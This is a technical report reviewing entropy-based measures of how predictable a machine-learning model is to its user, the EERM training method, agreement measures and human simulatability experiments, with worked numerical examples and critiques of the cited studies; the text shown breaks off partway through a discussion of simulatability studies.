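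The guarantee depends on keeping the test data separate. The counting estimator is also a log-loss, but it comes out too low because the proportions are tested on the same data points used to compute them. With 100 distinct signal values, the proportions predict their own data points perfectly but give no prediction for a new value. Trying twenty predictors and reporting the lowest loss on one test set reintroduces some of this bias, so choosing between predictors requires a separate set of data points. Even when the data are kept separate, the loss on a small test set can fall below H(ŷ|u) by chance.

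An upper bound on the entropy suits this purpose because it does not exaggerate how explainable a model is. Lower bounds are much harder to obtain. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a guaranteed lower bound on entropy cannot grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples, and recommends minimising the log-loss instead. This limit hardly matters for a yes-or-no filter, whose entropy is at most 1 bit, but it does matter for a model with a vast number of possible outputs. *Predictability Analysis of Regression Problems via Conditional Entropy Estimations* (2024) constructs an estimator that bounds the entropy from below, but its guarantee depends on knowing a distribution that has to be approximated in most applications.

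The method does not bound the mutual information, because the difference between two upper bounds is not itself a bound. D(p‖q) may also differ between the models being compared, so a model can look less explainable merely because its behaviour is harder for q to learn. Using the same kind of predictor and the same amount of training data for each model reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### The user is not an ideal observer

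The main conceptual gap in the score is that it ignores the user's mistaken beliefs about how the model behaves. If q is the user's beliefs, the same identity gives the user's average surprise as H(ŷ|u) + D(p‖q). The entropy is only the first term, which is the average surprise of an ideal observer who knows exactly how often each prediction goes with each signal. The second term is the extra surprise of a user whose beliefs are mistaken.

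The difference can be large. The keyword signal leaves 0.469 bits of entropy about the 300-flag filter, but a moderator who swaps the 90% and the 10% has an average surprise of 3.0 bits. She would do better to consider every decision a toss-up, which gives an average surprise of 1 bit. If she rules out something that does happen, her surprise is infinite.

Telling her the correct percentages would remove the divergence without changing the filter, but the 0.469 bits would remain until someone changed the filter or she found a better signal. To measure both terms, one can ask her for a probability instead of a guess before each decision. The average surprise under her stated probabilities, minus an estimate of H(ŷ|u), gives the divergence caused by her mistaken beliefs. This works less well if she answers carelessly, since a single "0%" can make the average infinite.

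The entropy can also overestimate how unpredictable the model is to the user. Suppose a moderator reads the whole message, but u records only whether it contains a keyword. She may predict the filter's output better than an ideal observer who knows only u. So H(ŷ|u) is a lower bound on her surprise only if u includes everything she uses.

### Limiting what the observer can work out

An ideal observer also has unlimited powers of calculation, and would learn as much from an encrypted message as from a plain one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore restrict the observer to a family V of prediction rules and define

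H_V(ŷ|u) = the lowest E[−log f(ŷ|u)] that any rule f in V can achieve.

The family V of prediction rules must allow the observer to ignore the signal u, so that receiving it never makes prediction harder. If V contains every possible rule, H_V(ŷ|u) equals the ordinary conditional entropy. A smaller family gives an equal or higher value. The reduction in entropy due to the signal, H_V(ŷ) − H_V(ŷ|u), is called V-information.

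Suppose a user notices two independent facts about each message, each true half the time, and the filter flags a message if exactly one of them is true. H(ŷ|u) is zero, because the two facts together determine the decision. But an observer who can only add up a weight for each fact does no better than chance, so H_V(ŷ|u) is 1 bit when V is the family of such observers. The definition can therefore represent the person who never learned algebra, who has the facts about the flat but can't work out the answer from them.

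It also changes how to interpret the estimators. The Gaussian formula gives the V-entropy of an observer limited to straight-line predictions with bell-curve errors. The extra uncertainty from fitting a line to a curved relationship is an estimation error for H(ŷ|u), but it is part of the V-entropy if the user can only make straight-line predictions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which would measure how much of an explanation's information the user could use beyond what the signal already provides.

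Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of V-information converge as data accumulate, if the family is not too complex. The guarantee is loose for small samples. For a yes-or-no filter and rules whose probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, the sampling term in their bound is about 1.03 bits at 1,000 data points and 90% confidence, more than the maximum possible entropy of 1 bit. Reducing that term to 0.1 bits takes about 106,000 data points. Actual errors may be far smaller than the bound.

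V-information accounts for limits on what the observer can calculate but not for mistaken beliefs, because its definition still picks the best rule in the family V. The moderator with her percentages reversed uses a very simple rule, but it is the wrong one. Xu and colleagues also do not provide a way to choose V for a particular person. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, had earlier defined interpretability relative to a "target model", which can be a person or a simple program, and measured how far information from a complex model lowers the target's error. Using a person as the target removes the need to guess which rules they can follow, but it requires an experiment.

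### What to report

A reader can judge an entropy score only with five pieces of information.

- **Signal:** what u is, who supplied it, and whether they had seen any labels or predictions beforehand.
- **Sample:** how many data points and users there were, where they came from, and how many data points share each signal value.
- **Estimator:** the method, any correction, the unit and, for a trained predictor, how the data were divided.
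- **Interval:** how much the result might vary with another sample. For the keyword signal, 1,000 messages give 0.469 bits plus or minus about 0.06 at 95% confidence, and 100 messages give plus or minus 0.19. With several users, the interval should reflect the choice of people as well as of data points. *Evaluating Explainable AI* does this by repeatedly resampling both.
- **Baseline:** H(ŷ), and the estimate after randomly shuffling the signals among the data points.

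An interval does not reveal bias. If 100 data points have 100 distinct signal values, every resample gives an estimated entropy of zero, so the interval has zero width around the wrong answer. Shuffling the signals across data points exposes this bias, because the estimate is still zero when the signals are paired with the wrong data points.

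## Training a model to be predictable for a user

Anyone who can estimate H(ŷ|u) can also train a model to keep it low, which Zhang and colleagues call explainable empirical risk minimisation (EERM). Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training data, while EERM balances a small error against how well the user's signal narrows down the predictions. The result is still a regression or a decision tree and comes with no explanations, but its predictions should surprise this user less.

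Most other methods either explain a model after it is trained or restrict developers to simple models, such as regressions with few weights. EERM changes only the goal of training, so in principle it could also work for complex models. Zhang and colleagues developed it for linear regression and decision trees, and left neural networks to future work.

### Two forms of the objective

In the penalised form, training looks for the model h that minimises

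L̂(h) + λ Ĥ(h|u),

where L̂(h) is the average loss on the training data, Ĥ(h|u) is an estimate of the conditional entropy, and λ is a number the developer chooses. λ acts as an exchange rate. At λ = 0.1, a model with one bit less entropy wins as long as its average loss is less than 0.1 higher. At λ = 0 the entropy has no influence and EERM is the same as ordinary training. As λ grows, the error matters less and less.

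The constrained form sets a limit η on the entropy instead:

minimise L̂(h) subject to Ĥ(h|u) ≤ η.

This is easier to explain to a client because "at most half a bit of uncertainty" means something by itself, unlike λ = 0.1. Going through all the values of η gives a curve of the lowest risk available at each level of entropy.

Statisticians use the term regularisation for adding such a penalty or limit. Developers normally use it to stop a model from learning the quirks of a small training set, and choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Zhang and colleagues also want the data to determine λ, but this method does not suit their purpose, because if making the model more predictable reduces its accuracy, the lowest held-out error will be at or near λ = 0, which amounts to ordinary training. Someone therefore has to decide how much extra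 error to accept for a more predictable model.

### The algorithm for linear regression

For a linear regression, Zhang and colleagues assume that the features and the user signal follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. As in the Gaussian estimator, the entropy is then ½ log Var(ŷ|u) plus a constant, with

Var(ŷ|u) = min over α of E[(ŷ − αu)²].

They replace the expectation with an average over the training data, and use the variance itself as the penalty instead of its logarithm. Training then consists in finding the weights and the number α that minimise the sum, over all training points, of

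(y − ŷ)² + λ(ŷ − αu)².

The first square is the ordinary error. The second is the distance between the prediction and the rescaled user signal. Both expressions inside the squares are linear in the unknowns, so any least-squares program can solve the problem. The factor α allows the signal to be in any unit. It can also be negative, so the method still works for a user whose ratings fall as the predictions rise.

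For a given α, the same weights also minimise the squared distance between ŷ and

(y + λαu) / (1 + λ),

which is a weighted average of the true label and the rescaled signal. EERM for linear regression is therefore ordinary regression on altered labels. With λ = 1, each training label moves halfway towards the value that the user's signal suggests.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the logarithm can be dropped because applying an increasing function to the entropy estimate only relabels λ or η. This is true for η, since a limit on the variance is also a limit on its logarithm, but not for λ. If all the weights shrink towards zero, the logarithm of the variance falls without limit while the squared error stays finite, so with the true entropy as the penalty, any λ above zero would lead to a model that always predicts the same value. The penalised algorithm works only because it uses the variance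 instead, which can't fall below zero and so produces a gradual compromise.

### One feature: a flatter line

With a single feature, ŷ = w₁x + w₀, and the constrained problem has an exact solution. The entropy is log|w₁| + log σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the feature for someone who knows u. With natural logarithms, the limit H(ŷ|u) ≤ η therefore becomes a limit on the slope:

|w₁| ≤ exp(η)/σ.

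The intercept w₀ doesn't affect the entropy, so it can take its best value, the mean label minus w₁ times the mean feature. The risk is then

Var(y|x) + Var(x)(w₁ − w\*)²,

where w\* = Cov(x,y)/Var(x) is the slope of ordinary regression. If w\* is within the limit, EERM keeps it. Otherwise it uses the steepest slope that the limit allows, with the same sign as w\*.

As an example with numbers made up for this report, suppose the feature x, label y and signal u each have variance 1, the covariance of x and y is 0.8, and the correlation of x and u is 0.6. Ordinary regression then has a slope of 0.8 and a risk of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Halving the slope to 0.4 lowers H(ŷ|u) by exactly one bit and raises the risk to 0.36 + 0.4² = 0.52.

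The user has learned nothing from this, because the correlation between ŷ and u is 0.6 for any positive slope and the mutual information therefore stays at −½ ln(1 − 0.6²) = 0.223 nats, or 0.32 bits. H(ŷ) has also fallen by one bit, so someone with no signal would find the new predictions easier to anticipate by the same amount. The whole gain comes from the predictions varying less, which is also why a near-constant model is easy to predict, though the effect is milder here.

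The covariance between the signal and the label does not appear in the solution. The signal affects the solution only through how tightly it limits the slope. In the example, the limit that gives this user a slope of 0.4 would allow a slope of 0.73 and a risk of 0.364 for a user whose signal has a correlation of 0.9 with the feature. A user whose signal is uncorrelated with the feature would get a slope of 0.32 and a risk of 0.59. All three models have the same entropy score, but the users who know least about the data get the worst predictions.

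Training for predictability may have a similar effect on much larger models. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained language models so that their behaviour matched their own stated rules. A predictor that could not see those rules was 73.0% accurate on the original model and 78.5% accurate after training that changed the model's behaviour. One possible reason the paper considers is that the behaviour shifted towards a generic default, which is easy to guess without any explanation.

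### Two features: a gain for the user

With more than one feature, EERM can change the relative weights of the features as well as the scale of the predictions. In another made-up example, two independent features each have variance 1, the label is y = x₁ + x₂, and the user looks only at x₁, so u = x₁. Ordinary regression gives ŷ = x₁ + x₂ and makes no errors.

The average of (y − ŷ)² + λ(ŷ − αu)² is now

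(1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² + λ(w₁ − α)² + λw₂².

Setting α = w₁ removes the third term, so the penalty does not affect w₁, which stays at 1. For x₂, the error is smallest at w₂ = 1 and the penalty is smallest at w₂ = 0. The best compromise is w₂ = 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 the model becomes ŷ = x₁ + ½x₂, and its risk rises from 0 to 0.25.

The part of the prediction that this user can't foresee has shrunk from x₂ to ½x₂, which lowers H(ŷ|u) by one bit, as in the one-feature example. But the part she can foresee is as large as before. Her signal now accounts for 80% of the variance in the predictions, up from 50%, so the mutual information rises from 0.50 to 1.16 bits.

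A developer could also have removed one bit by halving both weights. That would double the increase in risk and leave the mutual information unchanged.

| Change to the model | Risk | Change in H(ŷ\|u) | Change in H(ŷ) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, slope halved | 0.36 → 0.52 | −1 bit | −1 bit | 0.32 → 0.32 bits |
| Two features, EERM with λ = 1 | 0 → 0.25 | −1 bit | −0.34 bits | 0.50 → 1.16 bits |
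| Two features, both weights halved | 0 → 0.50 | −1 bit | −1 bit | 0.50 → 0.50 bits |

The entropy score improves by one bit in every row. Only the mutual information shows whether the model has become more closely aligned with the user or has become flatter, so anyone who trains with EERM should report the mutual information before and after training.

Even the real gain has a drawback that the user may not want to accept. EERM reduced the influence of x₂ because she doesn't look at it. If x₁ is a patient's visible symptoms and x₂ is a blood test that the doctor tends to overlook, the retrained model matches the doctor's expectations better but makes less use of the blood test.

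### Decision trees and a limit that excludes nothing

A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a word appears more often than a threshold. Its depth, d, is the largest number of tests it can apply before making a prediction. Zhang and colleagues use the constrained form for trees and require the first test to be the yes-or-no user signal.

For a given u, at most d − 1 tests remain. They can lead to at most 2ᵈ⁻¹ endpoints, and so to no more than that many different predictions, so the entropy is at most d − 1 bits. Zhang and colleagues use this upper bound as their estimate. The algorithm splits the training data by user signal and trains a separate tree on each part, with a maximum depth that depends on η.

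In the 2022 preprint, Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 2 bits, but they apply it to classifiers with two possible outputs. A yes-or-no prediction never carries more than 1 bit, however many tests precede it, so every such classifier meets the limit, even a filter that labels each message at random.

A lower η would not help much, because the preprint's algorithm rounds η up to a whole number of tests. A limit of 0.5 bits therefore allows one test after the signal. One test can split the messages in each group evenly, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. For yes-or-no predictions, the algorithm enforces its limit only at η = 0, where the prediction depends on the user signal alone.

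Depth is also a poor way to rank trees by entropy. A tree with a single test after the signal may flag half of the messages in each group and have an entropy of 1 bit, while a tree with ten more tests may flag 1% of them and have an entropy of 0.081 bits. Depth therefore fails the requirement that Zhang and colleagues set for their estimate in linear regression, which was that it should, with high probability, rise and fall with the true entropy.

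Limiting a tree's depth makes it easier to follow. With the preprint's setting, someone with the tree in front of them needs to check at most three conditions per message, including the keyword. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) supports this use of small models. In its study, people worked through models by hand, and they took longer when a model required more operations. Simulating a neural network sometimes took more than 30 minutes.

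That is simulatability in Lipton's strict sense. The entropy measures something different, because it concerns someone who has only the signal and no diagram of the tree. The depth limit is also the same for everyone, so the first test is the only part of the procedure specific to the user.

Because the tree's first test uses the signal, the tree needs it for every new message, while the regression algorithm needs it only during training. This is easy if a program can get the signal by searching for keywords. If the signal were a moderator's rating, she would have to rate each message before the filter could classify it.

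The developer could easily add a genuine limit by using counts to estimate H(ŷ|u) for each tree and rejecting any tree above, say, 0.5 bits. A tree that hardly flags anything would pass, so the developer would still have to check the risk and the mutual information.

### The two experiments

Zhang and colleagues tried the regression on weather records from Nuuksio in southern Finland, which the Finnish Meteorological Institute collected in 2020 and 2021. Each data point is a day, with its minimum temperature as the feature and its maximum as the label. To simulate users with different levels of knowledge, they added Gaussian noise to the true maximum. The noise had a standard deviation of 0, 5, 7.5 or 10, where 0 represents a user who already knows the maximum exactly.

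They estimated the means, variances and covariances from the data and put them into the one-feature solution. As they tightened the entropy limit, the slope shrank and the error grew, until the model forecast nearly the same maximum every day and its error approached the variance of the maximum temperature. For the same entropy, noisier signals led to larger errors.

Each of these results follows from the formula. The entropy is log|w₁| + log σ, so a different signal changes only σ, and the four curves of risk against entropy are one curve shifted sideways. The experiment shows what the trade-off looks like with realistic temperatures, but it gives no evidence that a flatter forecast is easier for anyone to understand. With only one feature, EERM also could not have brought the forecasts closer to any user's view.

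The tree experiment used about 25,000 Twitter messages that people had rated as hate speech, offensive language or neither. A message counted as inappropriate if most raters had chosen hate speech or offensive language. The features were word frequencies, weighted so that words common to many messages counted for less. The user signal was 1 if the message contained at least one of the five words that appear most often in inappropriate messages, and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues trained on roughly 90% of the messages and tested on the rest, with a limit of 2 bits. Both the 2022 preprint and the 2024 journal article report a test accuracy of 0.929 with this limit.

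This shows that a small tree can classify these messages quite well, but Zhang and colleagues do not compare it with an ordinary tree or report how often a constant answer would be right. If four in five messages were inappropriate, for example, calling all of them inappropriate would give an accuracy of 0.8. They also don't report H(ŷ|u), the quantity the method is supposed to control. Since the limit of 2 bits had no effect, the experiment does not test whether EERM makes a classifier more predictable.

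Neither experiment had human participants. A formula generated the temperature signals, and a word count supplied the keywords. A real moderator might have picked quite different words, since a word can be frequent in inappropriate messages because it is frequent in all messages. Both signals were also derived from the true labels, but a sound user signal should not be. Zhang and colleagues mention user studies as future work.

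*Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) had already shown that people can take part in the training itself. It used measurements on real people to guide a search for models that were both accurate and quick for people to simulate. The models that people found easiest often did well on a familiar proxy for interpretability, but the proxy varied between datasets. A proxy chosen in advance, such as tree depth, may therefore suit one dataset but not another.

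### A combined score and its hidden choice

To rank models that differ in both risk and entropy, Zhang and colleagues propose a score called E\*. They convert the empirical risk and the conditional entropy to a common scale on which 0 is best and 1 is worst. With L̃ and H̃ for the converted values, the score is

E\* = 2(1 − L̃)(1 − H̃) / (2 − L̃ − H̃).

This is the harmonic mean of 1 − L̃ and 1 − H̃, the same kind of average that the F1 score takes of a classifier's precision and recall. It equals 1 if both values are perfect and 0 if either is the worst possible. A model can't make up for a very high error with a very low entropy, which is sensible because a near-constant model easily gets a low entropy.

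The paper does not give a formula for the conversion or define the best and worst possible values. For regression there is no natural choice, because the differential entropy keeps falling as the slope approaches zero. A common solution is to use the lowest and highest values among the models being compared, but then E\* depends on which models are included.

The one-feature example shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer is choosing between slopes of 0.4 and 0.2, and the comparison also includes the ordinary slope of 0.8 and one very flat model.

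| Flattest model in the comparison | E\* for slope 0.4 (risk 0.52) | E\* for slope 0.2 (risk 0.72) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Slope 0.025 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

When the flattest model has a slope of 0.1, the model with a slope of 0.4 is a better choice than the one with a slope of 0.2. Replacing the flattest model with an even flatter one, which nobody would want to use, makes the 0.2 model the better choice, even though neither candidate has changed.

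Zhang and colleagues report that E\* is low for the weather model when they pursue only accuracy or only explainability, and higher in between. This conversion would produce that pattern for any dataset, because the most accurate model on the curve has the highest entropy and the flattest model has the highest risk, so both score zero.

E\* also gives risk and entropy equal importance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that policy-makers should put explainability first for the general public and accuracy first for expert research, but the formula has no weights for setting these priorities. Reporting risk and entropy separately, with their units, avoids both problems. It does not identify a single best model, but it explicitly leaves that choice to the people the model will affect.

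### When the signal helps accuracy

EERM does not always make a model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues expect it to reduce the risk when the user signal correlates strongly with the label, as an expert's might, and to increase it when the two are nearly uncorrelated.

EERM can achieve a lower risk than ordinary training only when data is limited. Ordinary training finds the model with the lowest average error on the training data, so EERM can't do better there. With unlimited data, the same would be true of the risk. With few data points, however, ordinary training also picks up accidental patterns, which a good signal can suppress.

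Suppose the label depends on x₁ and random noise, but not on x₂. In a small sample, ordinary regression might by chance give x₂ a weight of 0.5, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the risk on new data. If the user looks only at x₁, EERM with λ = 1 halves this weight (assuming the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in the sample), and the added risk falls to about 0.06. In the earlier two-feature example, the same halving raised the risk by 0.25 because x₂ did affect the label.

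So the penalty reduces the weight on whatever the user ignores, whether it is noise or valuable information. The correlation between the user's signal and the label doesn't reliably show which it is. The correlation was 0.71 in the example where the penalty did harm, and it would be only about 0.2 in the example where the penalty helped if the noise had a standard deviation of 5. A developer should instead check whether the features contain information about the label that the user's signal lacks, and whether there are enough data to learn it.

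Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse whether requiring interpretability reduces accuracy, without defining interpretability. They treat the requirement as a restriction on the set of classifiers from which empirical risk minimisation may choose. Whether accuracy suffers depends on whether the restriction adds risk, so interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate.

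The constrained form of EERM is a restriction of this type, except that the permitted set differs from user to user. If the user in the two-feature example looked at the sum x₁ + x₂ instead of x₁ alone, the perfect model ŷ = x₁ + x₂ would have no penalty at any λ, so requiring predictability would not reduce accuracy. Accuracy and explainability can therefore trade off for one user but not for another, even with the same data and kind of model.

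### Agreement instead of entropy

Jung has since proposed a different quantity for use in training. Pfau and Jung (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, still find no universally accepted metric for explainability. Their own proposal is to have the user predict the label for a set of unlabelled data points and to measure how far the model's predictions differ from the user's:

E⁽ᵘ⁾(h) = average of L′(u(x), h(x)) over those data points.

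Here u(x) is the user's prediction for a data point with features x, and L′ is a loss function, such as the squared difference. The notation resembles the older score E(h|u), but a lower value now means a more explainable model, rather than a less explainable one. Pfau and Jung equate u(x) with the user signal of the 2024 article, but u(x) is much narrower, because a user signal can be a keyword or an EEG recording, neither of which is a prediction of the label.

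A developer can add the new measure to the ordinary loss as a penalty with a chosen weight, or add the user's predictions to the training set as labels. The second method requires no change to the training program. Pfau and Jung treat the two methods as equivalent when both losses are the same, but this holds for only one weight. Adding 200 user-labelled points to 1,000 ordinary ones has the same effect as a penalty with a weight of 0.2. To match a weight of 1, each user-labelled point would have to appear five times.

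For a panel of experts, Pfau and Jung suggest comparing the model's numerical predictions with the experts' average, but this can hide disagreement. If one doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for two days and another expects ten, a model that predicts six matches the average but surprises both doctors.

Measuring agreement instead of entropy removes the reward for flat predictions. In the one-feature example, let u be the user's forecast of y. A penalty with a weight of 1 on the squared difference between ŷ and u reduces the slope from 0.8 to 0.7. No weight brings the slope below 0.6, which is the slope that best reproduces the user's forecasts. The older regression algorithm reduces the slope to 0.49 at λ = 1 and towards zero as λ grows. A filter that hardly flags anything also scores badly under the new measure, unless the user would hardly flag anything either. A user whose guesses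 are always wrong no longer counts as anticipating the model perfectly.

However, a user can predict a model's output without agreeing with it. Pfau and Jung base their definition on simulatability, but they ask users to predict the label, not the model's output. A doctor may know from experience that a model recommends a scan for every patient over 80, although she would recommend one for only half of them. She can predict all of these recommendations, yet the measure counts half of them against the model.

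Pfau and Jung recommend the measure especially for fields such as healthcare, where experts can compare their own predictions with the model's. But training a model to agree with an expert also teaches it her mistakes. If she overestimates every patient's stay by one day, the penalty raises the model's predictions too, whereas a constant shift would not affect the conditional entropy. Such training also makes the model less useful as a second opinion. If her forecast in the two-feature example is x₁, a penalty with a weight of 1 halves the model's weight on x₂, as EERM does, and x₂ is the only information in the model's prediction that she did not already have.

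## Testing whether people can anticipate a model

Unlike Pfau and Jung's measure, a simulatability test requires people to predict the model's answer, so a user who correctly predicts a recommendation gets full credit even if she disagrees with it.

The entropy measure tests whether a person can anticipate the model if the user signal is the person's own guess, g, at the model's output. If the model has two equally common outputs and the person mistakes each for the other equally often, H(ŷ|g) depends only on the share of correct guesses. It is 0.469 bits for someone who guesses right 90% of the time and 1 bit for someone who guesses right half the time.

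A guess can't contain more information about the prediction than whatever the person based it on, so H(ŷ|g) is at least as high as the entropy of the prediction given everything they noticed. With the 300-flag filter, user A's guesses lose no information, because each one shows whether the keyword was there. User B's best guess is always "not flagged", which leaves the full 0.881 bits of uncertainty. B's signal would leave only 0.846.

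### How the test works

A typical test compares people who have seen explanations with people who have not:

1. Everyone studies some data points together with the model's predictions. One group also sees an explanation of each prediction.
2. Everyone receives new data points without the predictions.
3. Each person guesses what the model predicted for each new data point.
4. The researcher compares the guesses with the actual predictions and calculates how much better the group with explanations did.

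In forward simulation, people see a data point and guess what the model will predict for it. In counterfactual simulation, they see a data point and the model's prediction for it, then guess what the model will predict after a specified change to that data point.

Researchers disagree about whether people should see explanations in the second step. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version included them, but many explanations reveal the prediction. *ConSim* (2025) therefore withholds them in that step, so people can use only what they remember from the first. This is harder for participants, but it comes closer to testing whether they have learned how the model behaves.

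Some researchers now replace the participants with language models, although these can bypass the explanations, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns.

### An early test in bits per second

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, scored people's answers in bits. Their information transfer rate is

ITR = I(a;ŷ) / t,

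where a is the person's answer, ŷ is the model's prediction and t is the average response time in seconds. They divided by time because they took fast, accurate answers as a sign of intuitive understanding.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk received two tasks: sorting books into nine categories by their descriptions, and deciding whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each task had its own trained logistic regression model, which added up a weight for every word in the text. The models classified about 86% of the books and 87% of the reviews correctly.

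Nine workers answered each item, and each worker saw one of three versions, assigned at random. One version had no highlights, and the other two each had three highlighted words, chosen by LIME in one and COVAR in the other. LIME deletes random words from a text, records how the model's output changes, and picks the words that affect the output most. COVAR picks the words in the text that vary most closely with the model's predictions across the whole dataset.

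| Task and highlights | Correct answers | Seconds per answer | Bits per second about the prediction | Bits per second about the true label | Trust coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, none | 61.7% | 8.67 | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.946 |
| Books, LIME | 64.5% | 8.10 | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.956 |
| Books, COVAR | 65.9% | 8.12 | 0.189 | 0.197 | 0.959 |
| Reviews, none | 78.0% | 8.91 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.713 |
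| Reviews, LIME | 81.7% | 7.18 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.961 |
| Reviews, COVAR | 84.5% | 6.66 | 0.072 | 0.060 | 1.215 |

Both kinds of highlights raised the rate in both tasks, and COVAR raised it most. The rates cannot be compared between tasks, because a choice among nine categories can carry up to 3.17 bits and a choice between two at most 1 bit.

Multiplying a rate by the response time gives the information per answer. For the reviews, this rose from about 0.18 bits without highlights to 0.48 bits with COVAR, while the response time fell by a quarter. Most of the improvement therefore came from more informative answers rather than faster ones.

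As a check, Schmidt and Biessmann highlighted random words in the book descriptions. This lowered the rate by 4.5% compared with no highlights, so the mere presence of highlights does not explain the gain.

The trust coefficient in the last column divides the rate for the model's predictions by the rate for the true labels. If it is above 1, the answers are more informative about the model than about the truth. This happened only with COVAR on the reviews, and Schmidt and Biessmann concluded that those workers relied on the model too much. The same response time appears in both rates and cancels, which leaves I(a;ŷ)/I(a;y). The coefficient therefore does not reflect how long people take to decide, although Schmidt and Biessmann say it does.

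Combined with the 4.5% drop, the coefficient of 0.673 for random highlights implies that they gave workers about a third more information per second about the true categories than no highlights did. That is implausible unless the control group in this separate experiment was very different from the one in the table.

### What the workers were asked

"Trust" is an odd word for what the coefficient measures, because the workers saw neither the model's predictions nor any examples from which to learn how it behaves. Schmidt and Biessmann asked them for the correct category or sentiment, so the information transfer rate measures how closely people's own judgements agree with the model, as Pfau and Jung's measure does.

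The workers could also see the highlights while they answered. COVAR chooses words that are typical of the predicted category, so a worker who sees "dull" highlighted can infer that the model predicted "negative". A correct answer reached this way is a result of leakage and does not show that the worker could anticipate the model's prediction for a review without highlights.

As with the entropy, people who are consistently wrong, such as a worker who mixed up the two buttons, can score well on the rate, so it needs to be reported with the share of matching answers.

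### Guessing the output by solving the task

A person can predict most of an accurate model's outputs without knowing anything about the model. If a model is right 90% of the time, anyone who can do the task perfectly will match 90% of its outputs just by giving the correct answer.

The 2019 figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. Without highlights, the workers were right about 78% of the reviews and the model about 87%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.78 × 0.87 + 0.22 × 0.13 = 71% of the reviews. Assuming that disagreements are equally common in both directions, 0.18 bits per answer corresponds to about 74% agreement, so solving the task accounts for nearly all of the agreement. With COVAR, the same calculation predicts 76% agreement, but 0.48 bits corresponds to about 88%. The highlights seem to have drawn workers towards the model's mistakes as well as its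 correct answers.

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) argued that predicting the output of a nearly perfect model is almost the same task as labelling the data, so they asked people for the true label and calculated the information transfer rate from those answers alone. For film reviews, people were right 87% of the time without highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted words, whereas highlighted words had improved accuracy in the 2019 study. The two studies used different models and highlighted different amounts of text, and the 2021 participants were better at the task to begin with, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

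Researchers can separate knowledge of the model from skill at the task by testing people on equal numbers of the model's correct and incorrect predictions. If there are only two possible outputs, someone who solves every case but knows nothing about the model will predict its output half the time, which is no better than chance. Testing people only on the model's errors is worse, because participants who realise that every case is an error can then get full marks by always choosing the incorrect answer.

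Balancing changes what the score means, because errors make up a far larger share of the test than of the model's normal predictions. Suppose a model with two outputs is right 90% of the time, and a user anticipates 95% of its correct predictions and 30% of its errors. A second person knows nothing about the model but solves the task perfectly.

| Person | Correct guesses on a balanced test | Correct guesses on ordinary data |
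|---|---|---|
| Knows some of the model's errors | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| Solves the task perfectly | 50% | 90% |

The balanced test shows that the first person knows something about the model, but the second would be surprised less often in practice. If researchers report the results for correct and incorrect predictions separately, readers can calculate both figures.

Subtracting the score of a group that saw no explanations removes the effect of the skill people bring to the test, but not the effect of any skill they gain from the explanations. COVAR raised the workers' accuracy on the true sentiment by 6.5 percentage points, which alone would have made them agree with an accurate model more often.

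Another correction, from information theory, is to condition on the true label. I(g;ŷ|y) measures how much information the guess g adds about the prediction ŷ for someone who already knows the correct label y. It is zero for the person who solves the task perfectly. For the user who anticipates some errors, it is about 0.04 bits out of a possible 0.47 if the model errs equally often on both labels. This measure requires no balancing, but estimating it requires enough model errors. Schmidt and Biessmann had the data for a similar calculation with their workers' answers but did not report one.

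### Tests with balanced cases

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal combined several of these precautions. They kept the explained examples separate from the test cases in forward simulation, measured each person's accuracy before and after the explanations, and balanced the cases the model got right with those it got wrong. They also required people to guess on every case, so a method could not score well by applying only to a few easy ones.

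Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and who made 2,166 guesses in total. One neural network classified excerpts from film reviews, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal tried five kinds of explanation:

- LIME, which listed influential features and their weights;
- Anchor, which gives a rule that is usually sufficient for the prediction;
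- a similar known case, or prototype;
- a series of small edits that changes the prediction;
- a combination of the other four.

Before seeing explanations, the students guessed right for about 63% of the reviews and 71% of the incomes. LIME improved their guesses about incomes by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 8.8. Prototypes improved counterfactual guesses by 9.5 points, plus or minus 8.6. No other change was statistically significant. With ten comparisons by data type and ten by test type, one significant result could easily be due to chance. The intervals are also wide enough that some of the other explanations may have helped.

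One case shows how an explanation can fail in a counterfactual test. A review called a film "bittersweet", and the model classified the review as positive. Anchor's rule was that this word was sufficient for the prediction. The altered review said "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and didn't indicate that the model would now predict "negative".

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues objected that Hase and Bansal's participants always answered without explanations before answering with them, so practice could have improved their later scores. They also objected to showing participants the true labels during training. In their own experiments, each person was in only one group and saw no true labels. One group saw heatmaps that marked visually conspicuous areas regardless of the model, to check whether any heatmap would make people pay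 more attention.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed data from about 240 people for each of three datasets. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, guessed its predictions for seven new images without explanations, and repeated this twice. The Utility score is the accuracy of people who trained with explanations divided by the accuracy of those who trained without them.

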